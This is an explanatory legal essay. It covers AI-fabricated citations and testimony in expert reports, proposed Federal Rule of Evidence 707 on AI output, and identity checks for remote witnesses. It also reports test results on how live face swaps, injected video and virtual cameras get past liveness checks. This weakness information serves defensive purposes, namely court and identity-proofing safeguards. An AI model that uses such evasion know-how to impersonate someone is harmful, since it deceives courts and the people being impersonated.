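Courts have not settled on one penalty. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a copyright case in California, an AI tool used to format the citations in an expert's declaration made one of them up. The citation's link led to a real article, and the court struck only the paragraph containing the citation, according to Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025). That penalty seems more fitting for a formatting error than excluding the whole declaration, because a reader could still find the source and check whether it supported the point. Nobody could do that with the two nonexistent articles Hancock cited.

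At trial, and on a motion for summary judgment, the governing test is Rule 702. The party offering an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

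Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision on expert evidence, judges can consider whether a method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. An expert who relies on AI has to meet this test for the AI's contribution too.

A party can lose a case because of an unreliable expert report, as happened in *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a federal case in Tacoma. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer conceded helping to prepare the expert reports with two AI tools that she said she did not understand. The experts apparently did not check the citations. In August 2026 the court found one expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702 and excluded them. Without that evidence the plaintiff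 could not resist summary judgment, and she lost her case for good.

An expert who cites a non-existent source without noticing gives a judge reason to doubt the expert's care, which the judge has to rely on when they cannot repeat the work. The false citation doesn't prove that the expert's method is unsound, since an engineer could measure a crack correctly and then cite a handbook that doesn't exist.

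*LeDoux* also raises the question of authorship, which Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) treats as the deeper one. Lawyers may help an expert write a report, as they did long before AI, but the opinions must be the expert's own. If a lawyer's chatbot drafts the reasoning and the expert only signs it, the court hears a real person give an opinion that isn't their own, and the signature hides where it came from.

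AI can put invented testimony into a real expert's report. In a whistleblower's suit over payments for anaesthesia, an expert report included made-up testimony from the federal agency that runs Medicare and a joint statement that two medical bodies had never issued. According to The Texas Lawbook, the legal ethics scholar Nancy Moore concluded that the whistleblower's lawyers had breached their duties by submitting the report. She thought that missing sources and odd formatting should have alerted them, and that deliberately failing to investigate can count as knowledge. The government later moved to dismiss the case just before trial without giving reasons, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Any link between that motion and the report is therefore a guess.

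An opponent can find such errors by looking up every source, as the plaintiffs in *Kohls* evidently did. The search should cover quotations and testimony as well as article titles. At the deposition, the opponent can ask which tools the expert used, for which passages, what prompts the expert typed, and who checked the results. Federal rules protect drafts of an expert's report, and lawyers may argue that prompts are protected too. But the rules don't prevent anyone from asking the expert to explain a paragraph of the report without looking at it.

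*Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* (Mosby, 2026), written for the UK's Expert Witness Institute, advises experts not to use any tool they do not fully understand. It also warns them not to assume that they will spot errors in their own field by eye. Hancock, an authority on misinformation, missed such errors in his own field.

### Matter of Weber

Owen Weber accused his aunt Susan, who managed a trust for him, of waiting too long to sell a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. Charles Ranson, an expert on trustees' duties, calculated what the trust would have earned by selling the house earlier and investing the money in an index fund. While giving evidence, he disclosed that he had checked his figures with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot.

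Ranson could not remember what he had typed into Copilot or say which sources it had used or how it arrived at an answer. He insisted that experts in his field generally accepted such tools but could not name a publication that said so. Judge Jonathan Schopf then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the same fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000, none of which matched Ranson's figure.

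In *In re Weber* (2024), the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court held that a lawyer must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether to admit it. New York uses the older *Frye* test, under which specialists in the field must generally accept a method. The state's highest court had approved AI-assisted DNA software under that test, but only after experts had explained the mathematics and produced peer-reviewed articles. In *Weber*, nobody had offered similar evidence for Copilot, the AI tool at issue.

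The judge's experiment does not show how accurate Copilot was, because he did not set out the correct figure. The three answers differ by only about 0.3 per cent, and they could all be close to it or all be wrong. He also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, but its advice to have experts verify its work does not measure its accuracy. His better point was that Ranson could not explain the check, which would still be true if the three figures had been identical.

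Ranson's use of AI did not decide the case. The judge had already rejected his calculations because, among other faults, they began more than three years before the trust owned the house and left out the $485,000 from its eventual sale. The judge had also found no breach of duty, so there were no damages to calculate. His ruling on disclosure does not bind other trial courts, and it is unclear how much it covers. It applies to evidence that AI "generated", but Ranson had used Copilot only to check figures. It also defines AI to include any "computational mechanism" that simulates human intelligence.

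### When nobody stands behind the output

Ranson had to answer questions, but a party may offer a program's conclusion without calling an expert. Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it may not apply. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a face-recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. A party might also submit a computer record with a written certificate instead of a witness. The hearsay rule helps little because it relies on cross-examination, and a program can't be cross-examined.

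The closest existing rule is Rule 901(b)(9), one of the ten examples of authentication. It lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process or system behind it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal it. He argues that it concerns whether a whole system works, which belongs under the stricter test for experts, whereas the other examples help show that a particular letter or recording is genuine. Daniel Capra, who drafts the committee's proposals, agrees that the wording confuses authenticity with reliability, but he fears that repeal would cause problems for evidence from simple machines such as electric scales.

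*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, found only nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. Nearly all concerned phones, computers, satellite positioning and similar technology, and the party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two. Thirteen mentioned a knowledgeable witness as another way to authenticate the evidence. Repeal might therefore change little, though a count of written opinions misses evidence that nobody disputes, such as readings from scales and blood-pressure machines. The committee has not changed the rule.

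The committee has proposed a new Rule 707. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's test to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Of the 59 written comments, three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft, which now refers to artificial intelligence and drops the exception for instruments.

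The revised rule would apply when no expert presents an AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party offering the output would have to meet the four requirements that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony.

The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could instead accept other proof that the data, the methods and their application were sound, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give reasonable notice, so the other side had a fair chance to respond. The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof. The committee had in mind facts such as distances from Google Maps.

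For the face-recognition match, the judge would ask whether the training data represented people like the suspect and whether anyone had tested the program on images of similar quality. The judge would also ask whether outsiders could audit or reproduce the result, and whether the opponent had enough information to challenge it. Under the draft note, if no one can explain how a system works, the judge would usually exclude its output unless both an expert can describe how it was trained and validation studies show a low error rate.

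The definition of AI comes from a 2020 statute and covers any machine-based system that can, for goals set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this could include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The breadth of the definition would matter less than it seems, because the rule covers only output that would have to come from an expert if a person gave it, but parties would certainly argue about it.

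### The dispute over Rule 707

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in February 2026. It argued that AI output often takes the place of expert testimony, so a party should not be able to avoid the safeguards for experts by not calling one. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, made the same point at the May meeting. She distinguished between copying a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and feeding them into an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could currently admit such inferences through an ordinary witness without any reliability test.

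The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supports the rule's aim but predicts that it would instead let in more unreliable testimony. Experts are expensive, so a rule that sets conditions for using AI evidence without one may well encourage parties to do so. However, the foundation was objecting to the 2025 text, and the revised text meets much of the objection by ordinarily requiring an expert.

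Roth understood the requirement to "provide" an expert as one that a party might satisfy with a written statement to the judge, so the jury could still receive the program's conclusion with nobody to cross-examine. The committee considered also requiring an expert at trial, but preferred the looser version because some systems may become easier to validate without an expert. In its draft note, it suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. A warning is a weak substitute for cross-examination, particularly in a criminal trial, where the right of confrontation may also limit how experts use other people's findings.

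The Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that AI evidence without an expert was still a future problem, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power over how evidence is presented. She also said that many familiar tools mix AI with other software, which would make it hard to tell what the rule covers. The defenders' examples are reasonable evidence that the problem already exists, but they don't show how common it is. The Federal Judicial Center's survey doesn't show this either, because it was about deepfakes. The department is right that judges already have the power to demand an expert, but a power that a judge may choose not to use protects an opponent less than a test that the other side must pass.

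Even if the rule is adopted, a party could avoid it by finding a professional willing to sign the program's output, because the rule would apply only when no expert testifies. Rule 702 would then govern, and the opponent would need to ask the questions Ranson could not answer about what went into the tool, how it reached the result, and why anyone in the field should trust it.

The committee decided in May not to publish the revised text yet and to present it to technology experts at its October 2026 meeting. According to the Texas essay, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2029.

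## Identifying a witness who testifies by video

Witnesses, including experts, may now testify from another city or country. Carolino (2026) reports in *UK justice ministry rolls out technology for remote hearings pilot* that courts in England and Wales hold tens of thousands of remote and partly remote hearings each month, and that police and prosecutors plan to have more officers give evidence by live video link. People in the courtroom see these witnesses only on video, which may come from a camera or from software that imitates one.

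### When a federal civil court allows it

Rule 43(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires trial witnesses to testify in open court. A judge may allow live testimony from elsewhere only "for good cause in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards". The drafters' 1996 note on the rule focuses on sudden obstacles, such as an accident or illness. Judges still follow that note closely, according to research published by the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to these rules. A party whose main witness has always lived abroad may therefore find it harder to get permission than one whose witness was recently injured.

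The committee is considering whether to delete "in compelling circumstances" and keep the other two conditions. Its working draft argues that if witnesses who can't come to court aren't allowed to testify remotely, they will usually give evidence by deposition, which may be out of date by the trial and often loses jurors' attention. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, argues for keeping the current wording in its submission *The “Compelling Circumstances” Requirement for Remote Testimony Should Not Be Removed* (2026) because testifying face to face encourages honesty and helps jurors judge a witness. Bloomberg Government's *Judicial Proposal to Ease Remote Testimony Limits Draws Concerns* (2026) reports that one chief judge feared being "besieged" with requests if the standard were lowered.

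The committee's researcher found no decision in which a judge wanted to allow remote testimony but felt that the phrase prevented it. This is only weak evidence that the phrase does no harm because, as the committee points out, few judges would bother to write that down. The stricter wording stands for now. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* does not list an amendment to Rule 43.

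Neither the current rule nor the draft specifies any safeguards. The draft note would require the party offering the witness to satisfy the judge that the transmission will be secure and that safeguards will be in place. A subcommittee tried to list safeguards but gave up, partly because lawyers might then insist on "approved" methods in cases where those methods didn't fit. That is a good reason to let the parties decide where the camera goes, but a weaker reason to leave out identity checks, since the question of identity arises with every remote witness. A rule could at least require the party to state how it checked the witness's identity.

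Depositions are easier to hold remotely because Rule 30(b)(4) requires only that the parties agree or the court order it. An officer, usually a court reporter, puts the witness under oath and states on the record who is present, but a reporter in a different place can name only the people the camera shows. Depositions usually take place well before trial, which leaves time to investigate any doubts about the witness's identity.

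Another pending change would let courts compel distant witnesses to testify at trial by video. In *In re Kirkland* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a subpoena could not do this. ArentFox Schiff's *No Courthouse, No Problem* explains that the amended Rule 45(c) would treat the place where the witness sits as the place of attendance, so a court in Los Angeles could order someone in Boston to testify from an office in Boston. The amendment would not change the test for allowing remote testimony, and Law360's *How Rule 45 Update May Change Remote Trial Subpoenas* warns that it may leave questions about foreign witnesses unresolved.

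A companion change to Rule 26 would make each side disclose before trial which witnesses it expects to appear remotely. Those disclosures are normally due 30 days before trial, so the opponent would have about a month to ask for identity checks. *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) records that the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure approved both changes in June and recommended them to the Judicial Conference. In its draft, the civil rules committee assumes that they will take effect in 2027.

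### England, China and the European Union

English civil courts have wider discretion, because Rule 32.3 of the Civil Procedure Rules lets them hear a witness by video without compelling circumstances. The official guidance, an annex to Practice Direction 32, warns that a judge may have less control over a witness at a remote site, and says the judge should give directions on seating so that everyone there stays visible. It also says parties should not assume that a foreign government will let people on its territory give evidence to an English court by video. The guidance has much more about rooms and equipment than about how to prove who the witness is.

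China's rules are the most specific about identity. Under the Supreme People's Court's Online Litigation Rules, in force since August 2021, participants register on the court's platform under their real names, and the court compares their identity documents online or uses an identity authentication service. It must verify their identities again at the hearing, and in person if necessary. The court designates a place for witnesses to testify or provides an online testimony room, so that they can't listen to the rest of the case or take instructions from others. A party with a reasonable objection can have the witness testify in the courtroom.

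A login shows who owns the account, but somebody else may be using it. The Chinese rules treat anything done through the account as the owner's act unless there is evidence of theft or a system fault, which is hard on an owner who doesn't know that someone has stolen the password. The approach also relies on a national identity system that the United States doesn't have.

The EU's Regulation 2023/2844, on digital tools in cross-border cases, is less useful for witnesses. Its video provisions for civil cases, which have applied since May 2025, cover parties and their representatives and leave the procedure to national law. To hear a witness in another member state, a court normally uses a separate 2020 regulation on taking evidence. The court can question a willing witness directly by video or ask a court in the witness's country to take the evidence. The second route is slower, but it puts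 a judge in the same room as the witness.

### The steps, and what gets past them

Identity checks should take place some days before the hearing, because a judge with a jury waiting is unlikely to stop and investigate a passport. A court clerk, or the lawyers for both sides, can meet the witness in a short private video session. Whoever does the check should also attend the start of the hearing or keep a still picture from the session, in case someone else appears.

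| Step | What it defeats | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document shown on camera | An impostor with no papers in the witness's name | A forged card, or a swapped face that matches the card |
| Document compared with the issuer's records | An invented card or number | A lookalike with a genuine card, or a false entry in the records |
| Call to an independently found number | An invented person, or an impostor the real person knows nothing about | A real person who has agreed to let somebody else testify |
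| Oath | Nothing directly, though it deters people whom prosecutors can reach | Anyone the authorities can't trace |
| View of the room | A helper or notes in plain sight | An earpiece, or text on the witness's own screen |
| Supervised location | A face swap, and most coaching | A live impostor with good papers, or a dishonest supervisor |

An ID card is hard to inspect over a webcam, so checking with the agency that issued it is stronger evidence of identity. US privacy law lets state motor vehicle departments release driver records, including photographs, for use in a lawsuit, so a party can compare the photograph on file with the face on the screen. For a foreign passport, often no one will answer such a request, and the checker may have to rely on the document itself.

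A separate phone call to verify the witness's identity works best while the witness is on screen. If the lawyer calls a number supplied by the employer's switchboard and the witness answers on camera, the call links the person on screen to that phone, at least for that moment. It would not expose a thief who has taken over the number or a colleague who has borrowed the phone.

The witness turns the camera slowly around to show the room before the oath and again after breaks. A second device placed to one side can show the witness's hands and screen throughout. Neither method would necessarily reveal smart glasses like those Laimonas Jakstys wore in the High Court.

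At a supervised location, the supervisor can handle the witness's passport, see the witness's face in person and provide a computer on which the witness has installed nothing. The location should not be the office of the lawyer calling the witness, since a dishonest client may have misled that lawyer too. A courthouse, a court reporter's office or a law firm chosen by the opponent is better.

Local law may restrict depositions of witnesses abroad. Japan allows American depositions of willing witnesses only on US consular premises, with a consular officer presiding, and mainland China does not let foreign lawyers take depositions on its territory. Parties should check local law first, because a deposition can be unlawful where the witness is located even if the witness is willing to testify by video.

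### The federal standard for identity proofing

Government agencies face a similar problem when people open accounts online. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the American standard for identity proofing, part of SP 800-63-4 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company or agency doing the proofing has to confirm that the documents and personal details are genuine, and then that they belong to the person presenting them.

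The standard grades documents as fair, strong or superior. An employee card may be fair, and a driving licence is typically strong. A passport with a chip counts as superior if the checker can verify its issuer's digital signature. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines three levels of confidence, called identity assurance levels (IALs).

| Level | Documents required | How the provider ties them to the person | Where |
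|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One, of at least fair grade | Several methods, such as a code sent to a confirmed address or telephone | Online or on site |
| IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Comparison by software or a trained person, a code posted to a confirmed address, or proof of control over a digital account or credential | Online or on site |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | Comparison of the face or another physical feature, with a sample kept on file | On site, with an agent in the room or watching a controlled kiosk by video |

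When a provider checks an applicant's identity over live video, the applicant must stay in view throughout, and the agent must be trained to spot manipulation and coercion. The provider also needs controls against altered video and *injection attacks*, in which someone replaces the real camera or microphone signal with false video or sound.

NIST did not write the standard for testimony, and it doesn't bind courts. A judge could still order identity proofing at a stated level as one of the "appropriate safeguards" under Rule 43(a), so the parties wouldn't have to invent a procedure. The kiosk option at IAL3 is similar to a video room in a courthouse, but it requires a supervised machine with built-in document scanners and physical protection against tampering, so a court would have to add equipment and train staff.

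A court order should require a face comparison, or a digital credential that carries a verified portrait. Specifying only "IAL2" is not enough, because a provider can reach that level by mailing a code instead of comparing faces. NIST accepts mailed codes because they make fraud slow and expensive for criminals who attack thousands of accounts, but it acknowledges that relatives and close associates can intercept them. Impersonating a witness is a single fraud, and may well be committed by someone close to the real person.

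Proofing also ends when the provider opens an account. If the witness logs in for the hearing two months later, the login shows only that somebody has the right phone or password. The court still needs to compare the person on the screen with the person the provider checked.

### When a second check adds nothing

Suppose an inspection of the witness's identity card misses 10 per cent of impostors, and a second check also misses 10 per cent. If the two checks fail independently, 100 of every 1,000 impostors get past the first and ten of those get past the second, so together the checks miss 1 per cent.

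Now suppose the second check is a notary looking at the same card. A forgery that passes the first inspection may well fool the notary too. In the worst case, the same 100 impostors pass both checks, and the two together still miss 10 per cent.

If two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of impostors, together they miss 1 per cent. If both checks rely on the same document, an impostor who passes the first is more likely to pass the second. If that likelihood rises to 60 per cent, the pair misses 6 per cent. A court should therefore pair a document with something from a different source, such as a call through the employer's switchboard or a person who has met the witness. NIST also lists confirmation through a separate channel among its defences.

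More checks also turn away more real witnesses. If each check wrongly fails 5 per cent of them, again independently, 9.75 per cent will fail at least one of two checks. Impostors are probably rare, so most people who fail a check would probably be honest. Among 10,000 remote witnesses, ten of them impostors, a single check with these error rates would flag nine impostors and about 500 honest people. The percentages are only illustrative, but if the real ones are similar, a failed check is a reason to try a different one before accusing anybody.

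### A real witness with a lawyer's answers

The witnesses in *Joven v. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream*, a wrongful dismissal case, would have passed every identity check. The case was in the Alameda County Superior Court in California, which also decided *Mendones*. Daily Journal's *Remote deposition coaching texts trigger rare tentative terminating sanctions* (2026) reports that two of the plaintiff's lawyers were questioning a company representative by video. One of them, Caitlyn Handy, noticed that he kept looking down before he answered and that his glasses reflected what appeared to be a phone. The two lawyers asked whether his lawyer was texting him, and he said yes.

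The other side eventually produced more than 70 text messages exchanged with witnesses during depositions. Judge Jamilah Jefferson called it "undisputed" that the company's lead lawyer had texted witnesses during parts of at least two depositions, telling them what to say and what to leave out. In one exchange, the lawyer told the witness whether to answer yes or no. The judge found from the testimony and the video that the witnesses appeared to follow these instructions.

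She issued a tentative ruling for terminating sanctions, which would in effect have decided liability against the company without a trial, because of the coaching and because evidence had been withheld and destroyed. The parties settled after two hearings, so the ruling never became final. The defence firm had paid $84,420, and the lawyer had left the firm. The case is good evidence that such coaching happens, but it is poor authority for terminating sanctions because the ruling was only tentative.

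A reflection in the witness's glasses and the witness's honest answer exposed the coaching. A witness who wore contact lenses and was prepared to lie might have avoided detection, although the messages would still have existed on two phones.

AI can give a witness answers without an accomplice. A program can transcribe the question from the call and display a suggested answer within seconds. Companies have sold such programs for job interviews since at least 2025. If the witness has loaded the case file, the suggestions may fit the documents better than an honest memory would. They can also appear beside the camera, on the same screen as the call, so the witness does not need to look down.

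No published ruling appears to deal with a witness who took answers from a chatbot during a remote deposition. The measures against human coaching partly apply here. The lawyers can agree, or ask the judge to order, that the witness will run no other program and keep no other device within reach. The examiner can ask, at the start and after each break, whether any person or program is supplying answers. That question worked in *Joven*. Having the witness testify on a computer at a supervised location is a stronger safeguard because the witness doesn't control the computer.

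The examiner can also ask about things that no document records, such as who stood nearest the door, and have the witness sketch the scene by hand. Software can invent an answer, but it may conflict with what other witnesses remember. Long pauses deserve attention, though interpreters and bad connections also cause them. If suspicion remains, the opposing party can request the witness's messages and chatbot history from the hours of the testimony. A program that ran on the witness's own computer may have left no history.

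### Three witnesses and what to ask of them

The simplest safeguard is to make everyone come to court, but this is hardest on poorer people. *Judges’ Crackdown On Virtual Hearings in Honolulu Adds Hurdles For Immigrants* (Hay and Thompson, 2026) reports that new immigration judges in Honolulu are requiring people to appear in person at least four times as often. Those who live on other islands have to pay for flights and childcare and may miss work, and anyone who doesn't appear faces an almost automatic removal order. A low-paid witness would face many of the same costs, but would have less reason to bear them than these immigrants, who are fighting their own cases.

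A records custodian, the employee who confirms that a company's invoices are genuine, often need not testify if nobody disputes the invoices. Rule 902 accepts a written certificate for ordinary business records, and the other side can admit that they are authentic. If testimony is necessary, a call through the company's switchboard and the usual oath are enough. The civil rules committee's draft calls a cross-country trip to give fifteen minutes of such evidence "exceedingly wasteful". Demanding a passport would intrude on the witness's privacy and add almost no protection, because an impostor could only give false evidence about documents that both sides already accept.

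A disputed fact witness, such as a former foreman who says that the builder ignored a crack, needs more checking. The foreman should show an identity document in a private session before the hearing, and the opponent should reach him on a phone number that did not come from the side calling him as a witness. The best check is for someone from the other side who worked with him to see him on screen and talk to him about the job. At the hearing, a second camera and the questions about devices guard against coaching. All this might take an hour or two of a lawyer's time. If his credibility is likely to decide the case, the judge has good reason to insist that he testify from a supervised room or in person.

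The checker should note which document the foreman showed and when, and keep no copy. Rule 5.2 of the civil rules requires lawyers to black out most of a social security number and a birth date in court filings, but not passport or licence numbers. A scan attached as an exhibit could therefore put those numbers on a public docket.

Identity checks justify the most expense when the only eyewitness to a fatal accident lives abroad and is unknown to either side. The witness should testify from a court, a consulate or a neutral office, where somebody handles the original passport and watches the witness throughout. Consular depositions can cost more than a thousand dollars in fees alone, which is prohibitive unless the claim is large. A genuine passport can't show that the witness was at the scene, so each side should also look for independent signs of that, such as a work rota or a police report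 from the day. These checks should finish early enough for the lawyers to travel and question the witness in person if something doesn't fit.

That eyewitness may be a refugee with no passport. Refusing to hear such people would punish them for their circumstances. NIST's standard lets trained staff, called trusted referees, handle applicants who can't meet the normal requirements, and it also lets other people vouch for an applicant. A court can similarly take sworn testimony from a teacher, employer or aid worker who has known the witness for years. The opposing party should be free to find and question that person independently.

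## Testing live video and sound for impersonation

An aid worker who vouches for a witness over a video link relies on recognising the witness's face and voice, and software can imitate both. Banks and other companies that enrol customers online use *liveness checks*, which test whether a camera or microphone is recording a person who is present at that moment. Courts could use them too, but published tests of these checks mostly involve people taking selfies or following short instructions, not witnesses answering questions for hours.

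### Why a check can miss injected video

In a *presentation attack*, an impostor shows a real camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen playing a video. An *injection attack* bypasses the real camera or microphone. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms, in which the impostor either sends prepared pictures of the real person or uses a live face swap.

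A check designed for presentation attacks can miss injected video and live face swaps. It may test for paper texture or the ripple pattern that appears when a camera films a screen, but injected video may contain neither. A check for blinking or natural movement also fails against a live face swap, because a living person is making those movements and only the face has been replaced.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, does not cover injected video. A court could therefore buy a product that did well under the standard but was never tested against an injection attack. In the federal identity-proofing standard, Temoshok and colleagues write that liveness checks make injection harder but are not enough to stop it. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), an evaluation of the age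 checks on adult websites in Europe, found that presentation attacks succeeded five times out of ten and that the other two kinds of attack tested succeeded more often.

### Attacks accepted and genuine people rejected

Testers report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that a check accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people that it rejects.

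The software gives each session a score, and whoever runs it sets the score at which a session fails. A stricter setting lets through fewer attacks but rejects more genuine people. Neither error rate means much alone, since a check that rejected everybody would let through no attacks. The federal standard requires that fewer than 7 per cent of impostors' presentation attacks succeed against remote face checks, but it sets no equivalent limit for injection attacks.

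### Passive checks

A passive check requires no action from the person. Software examines a picture or short video for signs such as skin texture, blinking and very small movements.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products in two rounds. The first used about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 presentation attacks, which are attempts to fool the camera with a fake, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Of the 15 passive products, which don't ask the user to perform an action, two stopped every attack. One product in the trial got 88 per cent of the printed and on-screen fakes wrong, but the median error rate across products was 2 per cent.

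Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 passive products met the department's threshold for attacks in the second round, held in 2025. That product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine people. These results are good, but they are for presentation attacks, so a court can't use them to estimate how often the product would catch a face swap injected into a video call.

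Passive detection also becomes less reliable as new generators appear, because the software learns the faults that particular generators leave in a picture and often does worse on generators it was not trained on.

### Requested movements

An active check requires the person to perform a randomly chosen action, such as looking left, smiling or covering one eye. A recording made in advance can't respond to an unexpected request, but a live face swap can, because it copies its operator's movements. Against a face swap, the request is useful mainly because an unusual pose may make the software draw the face badly, and a person or program still has to detect the errors.

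Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology ran the most relevant test, with six volunteers and 108 webcam sessions. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions. In the other 72, one of two publicly available programs gave them another person's face and injected the altered video. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8 per cent) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 per cent).

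The movements helped the detection software tell attacks from genuine sessions. Given one of each at random, it rated the attack as more suspicious 99 per cent of the time when it used the movements, compared with 88 per cent when it used only the still part.

Asking people to turn their head or lean seemed to work best, though the sample was too small to rank the requests reliably. Facial expressions such as smiling made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made detection worse against one of the programs, with the same measure falling from 91 to 84 per cent. That program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face, which may explain the result, but the researchers did not test it with the feature off. Earlier research had found that such requests worked against software from around 2022. The federal standard still lists moving an object in front of the face as an example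 of what trained staff should ask for on a video call.

Firc and colleagues also found that the same volunteer typically took about a second longer to complete a movement during an attack than without one. The difference was clearest when the volunteer had to cover part of the face. A request to move can therefore produce useful evidence even if the picture looks perfect, but only if someone knows how long the response should take on that connection.

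The study is small. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group, and two more accepted attacks would have doubled the first error rate. The researchers also left out sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many there were.

Commercial active checks have had mixed results against presentation attacks. In the first round of government testing, the median product accepted 85 per cent of genuine people and the worst accepted only 41 per cent. In the second round, a product from Idemia met every threshold, accepting 3.3 per cent of attacks and rejecting 4.8 per cent of genuine people.

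### When a judge asks a witness to turn their head

A judge who makes this request has no detection software, so the Brno error rates do not apply. The judge has to spot the fault by eye, which people do poorly. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72 per cent of deepfake videos and 79 per cent of real ones, and were equally confident about both. Results are worse for still pictures. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine studies of fake face images, reports that untrained people often did little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

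A judge can watch a witness for longer and ask for more movements than those participants could, but how much this helps is unclear. The judge learns very little if the face stays intact when the witness turns. A face that slips or flickers at the edge is a reason to investigate, though a bad connection can also distort a picture. Asking a witness to turn is easy, but it could do harm if the judge treats a successful turn as proof of identity and skips the telephone call to the witness's employer.

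### Reflected light and other prompts

In another kind of test, the screen shows a random sequence of colours or a pattern, and software checks whether the face or eyes reflect it at the right moments. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) proposed looking for the pattern reflected in the cornea, the clear front of the eye. To pass, a face swap has to reproduce the changing light on the false face in step with the screen.

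The signal is faint, especially from a small screen, and daylight or video compression can obscure it. Flashing colours are also unsafe for some people with epilepsy. Face-swap software has changed since 2022, so error rates from that period are a poor guide to how the test performs now. A court should not rely on the test without results for current software on an ordinary video call.

Researchers have since tried other signals. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) describes making the caller's phone vibrate and checking whether the video blurs as it should. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) describes estimating where on the screen the person is looking. Both are research methods, and a court would need to see either one tested on a range of real witnesses before using it.

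### Checking the camera and the device

Software can examine the source of the video instead of the face. Many injection attacks use a *virtual camera*, a program that the computer treats as a webcam. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity company Verigram built a detector that sends the camera commands to change its picture size and frame rate, then measures how it responds and how long it takes. Physical and virtual cameras tend to respond differently.

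They trained and tested it on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The results show how expensive a strict setting can be.

| Attacks accepted | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 14.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 68.3 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 91.7 per cent |

Even at the most lenient of these settings, the detector rejects one genuine person in seven, so it is hard to see why Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call the false alarm rate low. They say that training on more data improved the results, and they intend the detector to be used alongside other checks. Even a correct detection does not prove fraud, because people also use virtual cameras for innocent purposes such as adding slides or a background.

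More realistic faces do not weaken this kind of check, since it does not rely on the picture. However, an attacker may evade it by disguising the program or injecting the video by another route. The study did not test either method.

*Device attestation* is stronger in principle. Hardware in a phone or computer signs a statement that the device is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. The federal standard requires identity-proofing companies to look for signs such as virtual cameras and modified phones. It recommends, but does not require, attestation or a check that authenticates the camera itself, and it gives no error rate for either.

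Attestation doesn't verify what is in front of the lens, so an impostor could still point a trustworthy phone at a false face. It must be combined with a liveness check, and many older devices can't provide attestation. For an important witness, using a computer at a supervised location is simpler.

### Voices

Criminals already use cloned voices. In November 2026 a federal court sentenced a Florida man to 47 months in prison for impersonating a popular online streamer, partly by using AI to mimic the streamer's voice, according to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Investors lost about $260,000 in cryptocurrency to the scheme.

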